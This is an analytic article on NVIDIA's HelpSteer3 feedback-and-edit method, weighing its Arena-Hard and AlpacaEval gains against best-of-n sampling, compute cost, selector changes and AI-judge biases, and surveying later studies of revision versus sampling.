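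Length makes these gains harder to interpret. The models that gained most on Arena-Hard also lengthened their answers the most, and on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length, Gemma and Llama-3.3 barely changed. But AlpacaEval's requests are easier and may leave less to fix, so this does not show that length produced the Arena-Hard gains. Unlike Gemma and Llama-3.3, Nemotron gained clearly on AlpacaEval but only 2 points on Arena-Hard, where the intervals overlap.

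### Does the edit model need the critiques?

To find out, the team trained another edit model on the same edits without showing it the critiques. It is fair to compare this model only with the system before reinforcement learning, because that stage uses the critiques to define a good edit and cannot work without them. All rows below use Nemotron's drafts.

| System | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
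| Draft alone | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 |
| The same, before reinforcement learning | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 |
| Trained edit model without feedback | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 |
| Trained feedback model, Nemotron as editor | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 |
| Nemotron as both critic and editor | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 |

Editing with feedback scored 1.9 points higher on Arena-Hard and 3.0 points lower on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, arguing that a hard programming problem needs targeted criticism, while a question such as how the US states got their names needs little. On MT Bench, which they place between the two in difficulty, the systems scored almost the same, at 9.12 and 9.14 out of 10.

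Either gap could be due to chance. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.0 points for the Arena-Hard gap and from about −0.7 to 6.7 for the AlpacaEval gap. The difficulty explanation, though, depends on feedback having a different effect on the two benchmarks. That difference is 4.9 points, with a rough interval from 0.7 to 9.1, so it is better supported than either gap alone. These intervals do not include variation between training runs, and the benchmarks also differ in how much coding they contain and whether they adjust for length. Comparing easy and hard prompts within one benchmark would be a better test.

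A bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain the Arena-Hard result. On MT Bench, the edits made without feedback were about 11% longer, so a judge that favours length should have preferred them.

The AlpacaEval result may partly reflect a weakness in AI judges. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback on the error. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. A stronger Gemini model then judged the revisions. It preferred the one made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, with the rest tied. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. Feedback led to more changes in content, while the judge tended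 to favor changes in style.

A lower AlpacaEval score is therefore weak evidence that feedback makes simple answers worse. But the same bias cannot explain the whole pattern in HelpSteer3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the bias on hard prompts from Arena-Hard's second version, yet HelpSteer3's edits with feedback scored higher on the original Arena-Hard. The feedback in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study also included exact instructions for fixing a known error, which sampled critiques rarely include.

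### Can an ordinary chatbot do the same job?

When Nemotron both criticised and edited its own drafts, its Arena-Hard score stayed about the same, at 84.6. Its critiques were four to five times as long as the trained feedback model's, and it often asked for more detail in them. Editing made its MT Bench answers 63% longer. Nemotron scored 85.4 when it edited using the trained feedback model's critiques, but it sometimes began with phrases such as "Here's the edited response" or offered several versions, which a user would not want in the final answer. The trained pair scored highest, but the intervals for all these systems overlap, so the results only suggest that training both models helps.

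The size of the feedback and edit models made a clearer difference. The team also trained versions with 8 billion parameters, without the reinforcement learning stage. When these smaller models revised drafts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its scores fell on all three benchmarks, with Arena-Hard dropping from 18.3 to 15.8. When they revised Nemotron's drafts, its AlpacaEval score rose from 57.6 to 63.2, but its other two scores fell.

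This fits the results from Ji and colleagues, whose 2-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's AlpacaEval score from 55.0 to 58.3. Small correctors seem able to improve answers to simple requests, but the HelpSteer3 results suggest they struggle with harder ones. A follow-up, *Stream Aligner* (2025), makes the small model's task easier by having it work on one sentence at a time, copying sound sentences and rewriting the others.

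A large editor cannot always make up for a weak draft. Before reinforcement learning, the 70-billion-parameter feedback and edit models raised the small Llama's Arena-Hard score from 18.3 to 34.0, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 62.4 by answering the prompts itself. Anyone able to run the large edit model would do better on this benchmark by having a model of that size write the answer.

### Acting on criticism, and learning to criticise

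Even accurate criticism does not always lead to a correct answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with known answers and up to ten attempts at each. After every wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. On competition maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 26.7 points higher with these explanations than when told only that its answer was wrong. But every model's score levelled off below what it could have reached by using all the feedback.

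Depending on the task, between 62.8% and 100% of the remaining errors for two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 came from failing to act on clear and accurate feedback. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Jiang and colleagues suggest training models to use feedback better, as the HelpSteer3 team had done for open-ended requests with its human edits.

Other researchers have focused on the critic, rewarding it for the revisions that follow. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human-written critiques to maximise how often a fixed model corrected its code. Repeated rounds of critique and revision improved results by up to 106.1% in relative terms. *Critique-RL* (2025) adds a training stage for judging whether an answer is correct, so that the critic does not need an answer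 key in use.

For requests with no checkable answer, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) proposes training the critic by rewarding critiques that lead to revisions a judge prefers. The method improved both critiques and revisions across five tasks, and it could in principle give HelpSteer3's feedback model the training signal it lacks. But it doesn't train the model that makes the revisions, which the paper lists among its limitations.

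## Does feedback and editing beat best-of-n on Arena-Hard?

The largest feedback-and-edit set-up scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 88.5 for best-of-16 with the same selector. The gain is probably real, but the feedback-and-edit set-up also generated far more text than best-of-16. The headline score of 92.7 came from a newer selector, and NVIDIA has published no best-of-16 score with it.

### The scaling experiments

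Wang and colleagues took all drafts in these runs from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. For best-of-n, they sampled up to 16 answers and kept the one that their October 2024 reward model scored highest. They scaled up the feedback-and-edit system by adding more drafts, more critiques per draft or more edits from the same critiques. When a run produced several edited answers, they used the same reward model to choose one.

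Because many critiques only praise the draft, the team generated 64 to get 16 "effective" ones, which suggest an improvement. The feedback model mostly repeated itself after 16 samples at one level of randomness, so they drew 16 at each of four levels. They then ranked the critiques by how often they contained the words "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" or "but".

| Set-up | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | Text generated, in answers (estimate) |
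|---|---|---|
| One draft | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 1 |
| Best-of-2 | 86.4 (84.6–88.1) | 2 |
| Best-of-16 | 88.5 (87.3–90.0) | 16 |
| 1 draft, 2 edits from one set of critiques | 88.4 (86.7–89.6) | 5 |
| 1 draft, 16 edits from one set of critiques | 89.6 (88.2–90.9) | 22 |
| 1 draft, 16 effective critiques | 89.0 (87.5–90.3) | 15 |
| 2 drafts, each edited | 89.0 (87.6–90.2) | 8 |
| 16 drafts, each edited | 90.2 (88.6–91.4) | 67 |
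| 8 drafts, 16 effective critiques each | 91.0 (90.0–92.2) | 120 |
| The same with the newer selector | 92.7 (91.5–93.6) | 120 |

The last column is a rough estimate from average lengths elsewhere in the paper: about 2,200 characters for a draft, 440 for a critique and 2,600 for an edit.

Editing all 16 drafts gives the cleanest comparison, because best-of-16 used the same drafts and reward model. Editing added 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −0.5 to 3.4, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap between 91.0 and 88.5 is better supported, because the interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 4.2, even though the two scores' separate intervals meet at 90.0. The 91.0 may be slightly inflated, since the team used Arena-Hard results to decide which parts of the system to enlarge.

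### Is the comparison fair on cost?

Wang and colleagues write that the 91.0 set-up generates about 16 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models write in) as a single answer, similar to best-of-16. That figure fits the eight drafts and eight edits but leaves out the critiques. Eight drafts with 64 critiques each make 512 critiques, which contain about as much text as 100 answers and bring the total to roughly 120 answers. This estimate uses answer lengths from MT Bench. Answers on Arena-Hard may be longer, which would make the critiques shorter relative to the answers. But even if drafts and edits were twice as long, the total would still equal about 69 of those longer answers.

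Best-of-n might have scored nearly as well with that much text. Its score rose by 2.1 points between 2 and 16 samples, or 0.7 for each doubling. At that rate, best-of-120 would reach about 90.5, half a point below the feedback-and-edit system. That estimate could be too high, because the gains from sampling may well shrink as n grows. The team did not test best-of-n beyond 16 samples.

The evidence for editing is stronger in the smaller set-ups. Two edits from one set of critiques roughly matched best-of-16 with a third of the text, and two edited drafts did so with half. Compared with the same 0.7-point trend, every editing set-up in the table that used the older selector beats best-of-n by about 0.3 to 1.2 points for the same amount of text. Any one of these leads could be chance, and they are not independent evidence because they share drafts and a selector. Together they suggest that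 editing has a small advantage, perhaps a point, for the same amount of text.

The team acknowledges that its method of sampling critiques wastes computation, and suggests steering the feedback model towards constructive criticism as it writes. If every critique were useful, the largest set-up would need to generate only about as much text as 43 answers.

The feedback-and-edit system's delay is less of a problem than the amount of computation it needs. It can write all its drafts at once, then all its critiques, then all its edits, and the critiques are short, so Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as long as writing a single answer. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1 can take much longer because it has to write its thinking in sequence. Best-of-n is faster than either because it has only one round of writing. It also needs only two 70-billion-parameter models, while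 the feedback-and-edit system needs four, although those four can run on separate machines.

### The change of selector

After the main experiments, the team found that the October 2024 reward model did not always pick the best answer. They replaced it with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Select, and the score rose from 91.0 to 92.7. According to NVIDIA's model card (2025), they trained the new selector on 38,459 of the HelpSteer3 preference pairs. The 92.7 score therefore depends on the preference data as well as the critiques and edits.

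Neither the paper nor the model card gives a best-of-16 score with the new selector, which would probably have improved best-of-16 too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains that best-of-n works when the candidates differ in quality and the selector can detect the differences, and a better selector detects them more often. The last 1.7 points therefore can't be credited to editing, and comparing 92.7 with 88.5 would overstate what editing adds.

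### The ranking of March 2025

According to the paper's abstract, the system's score of 92.7 was the best on Arena-Hard as of 5 March 2025, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4 and DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. The leaderboard on NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page lists OpenAI's smaller o1-mini at 92.0. The lead over o1-preview is unlikely to be due to chance. The leads over o1-mini and R1 are 0.7 and 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, and the R1 score was given without a confidence interval. The system therefore seems to have caught up with the best reasoning models on this benchmark.

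This result was still notable because the model that wrote the drafts does not reason before it answers. Asking it to think step by step lowered its score from 85.0 to 81.2. But the system picks among several candidates, while the models it was ranked against give one answer, and R1 or o1-mini might also have gained from sampling and selection.

On 18 March NVIDIA reported a higher score, 93.4, using drafts from its newer Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which scored 88.3 alone. The 5.1-point gain is well outside the margin of error and shows that the system can also improve stronger drafts. However, this run also used the newer selector, and NVIDIA lists no best-of-n score for this model either.

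### Did people prefer the answers?

Eight of the team's own human annotators compared the enlarged system's answers with single answers from Nemotron on 50 general prompts, with three people judging each prompt. The team excluded six prompts on which at least one annotator had called both answers invalid. On the other 44, the system's answer was better 16 times, about the same 21 times and worse 7 times. Of the 16 wins, 13 were rated only "slightly better".

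If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time (two-sided sign test), so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The annotators most often cited factual accuracy, coherence and conciseness as reasons for their preference, so at least on general prompts the system does not seem to win just by writing more.

The check included no coding or multilingual prompts, although more than half of Arena-Hard is coding. It also compared the system with a single answer, so it does not show whether people would prefer an edited answer to the best of 16 samples.

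### Training models on the system's answers

A developer could avoid running the system for every user by training a model to imitate its answers, a method called distillation. The team ran the enlarged system, with Nemotron writing the drafts, on opening messages from the HelpSteer3 feedback data, then trained three models on about 21,850 of the results.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Answer length on MT Bench (characters) |
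|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.3 to 55.5 | 20.9 to 41.5 | 1,320 to 3,380 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.4 to 88.8 | 35.0 to 61.6 | 1,828 to 2,838 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | 85.0 to 88.4 | 57.6 to 61.3 | 2,200 to 2,508 |

Nemotron's result is the most informative because it was trained on improved versions of its own drafts. It gained 3.4 points, and with a single answer it matched its best-of-16 score. Llama-3.3-70B gained far more, but some of that must come from imitating Nemotron, which already scored 85.0. The team trained no model on Nemotron's plain answers or on its best-of-16 picks, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain depends on editing.

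For small models, distilling the system seems to work better than using it to revise their drafts. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 after training, compared with 34.0 when the large feedback and edit models revised its drafts. Training also made its answers more than two and a half times as long, which may have helped with the AI judge. But its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score also doubled, so length probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

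### How reliable is Arena-Hard?

Judge bias affects the comparison with best-of-n only if edited answers differ from sampled ones in some way the judge favours. They may well differ in length, since even one round of editing lengthened Nemotron's answers. Wang and colleagues report no answer lengths for the enlarged system or for best-of-16, so length could explain part of the 2.5-point gain.

Recent tests disagree about how serious this bias is. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 and found that length bias depends on the model family. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found very little length bias, below 0.011, when they compared two answers under one set of instructions. The order of the answers affected two of those judges much more, but Arena-Hard already reduces this bias by judging each pair in both orders.

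Small differences between scores are also hard to reproduce. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) ran the GPT-4.1 judge three times on identical answers to prompts from Arena-Hard's second version. The overall score moved by about one point, and 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to the next. The model ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 in the three runs. Its score was near 50, where more prompts are close calls, so results near 92 may be steadier. Even so, a lead of 0.4 or 0.7 points is weak evidence that one method is better.

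Changing the judge can affect scores more than chance does. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the overall score fell by about four points, more than the gap between 91.0 and the best-of-16 score. A new judge could shift both of those scores together, so this does not overturn the HelpSteer3 result, but the result is worth checking with a second judge.

Arena-Hard's makers validated it against human votes on Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that unequal conditions let some developers overfit to Chatbot Arena, and that quietly retiring models makes its rankings less reliable. These problems affect comparisons between companies' models more than the comparison between two ways of using Nemotron.

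The original benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a collection of results for 72 models, o1-mini and o1-preview from September 2024 are still first and second. A system that scores 92.7 against a GPT-4 model from 2023 also has little room to improve. The second version uses o3-mini as its baseline and Gemini 2.5 as its official judge, with an adjustment for style. The 500 prompts Yorke used from it are about half coding and half mathematics, so they are further from the speeches and research ideas that motivated HelpSteer3.

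NVIDIA's 2026 results for Nemotron 3 Super list scores of 73.88, 75.15 and 90.26 for three models on that version. These scores are not comparable with 92.7, because the prompts, baseline and judge have all changed. People also still compare newer models by live votes. In October 2026 the company that runs Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, was adding models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to its leaderboards, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

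Wang and colleagues also note that their prompts are old and that they skipped requests that had more than 4,000 words of input or needed answers of more than 2,000 words. People now give chatbots harder and longer tasks, so the experiments may not show how well editing works on those.

### Later comparisons of revision and sampling

Most later studies that hold computation equal use maths or science questions, where a program can check the answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and counted every token they wrote, including their critiques. Having a model criticise and rewrite its own answer did worse than sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was 3.6 points on one maths test and 6.3 on another. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling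 in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found parallel sampling better on competition maths. Simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

Other results favour revision. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that revision scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher than parallel sampling at equal token budgets on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. *PAG* (2025) describes a model trained to check and correct its own work. On maths problems, it needed about a quarter as much computation as parallel sampling to do as well.

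Training may explain part of the disagreement. Mirzaei and *PAG* both tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on problems from the same maths benchmark. Mirzaei found that untrained self-correction did worse than sampling, while *PAG* found that trained self-correction did better. HelpSteer3's feedback and edit models are also trained for their tasks, so Mirzaei's result is only weak evidence against them. For a retirement speech, sampling has to rely on a selector because no two drafts will be the same, so there is no most common answer to take.

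The few studies of open-ended tasks are more favourable to editing. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) sampled answers from small models to 120 open-ended prompts. On a typical prompt, nearly all the samples had the same meaning, and choosing among them by a vote added only 0.22 points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.37 between answers. A better voting method did not help, because the samples were so similar. Critiques could help in such cases, but the experiment did not test them.

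*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compared the two approaches more directly on an open-ended task, in which an AI creates realistic situations for testing another AI. Up to 16 rounds of critique and revision made the situations much more realistic, while choosing among up to eight parallel samples barely helped. But each extra round moved the situations further from their original instructions. Combining critique with sampling improved realism more slowly but kept the situations closer to the instructions. These results fit Wang and colleagues' position that feedback and editing is one of several useful methods and can work alongside best-of-n.
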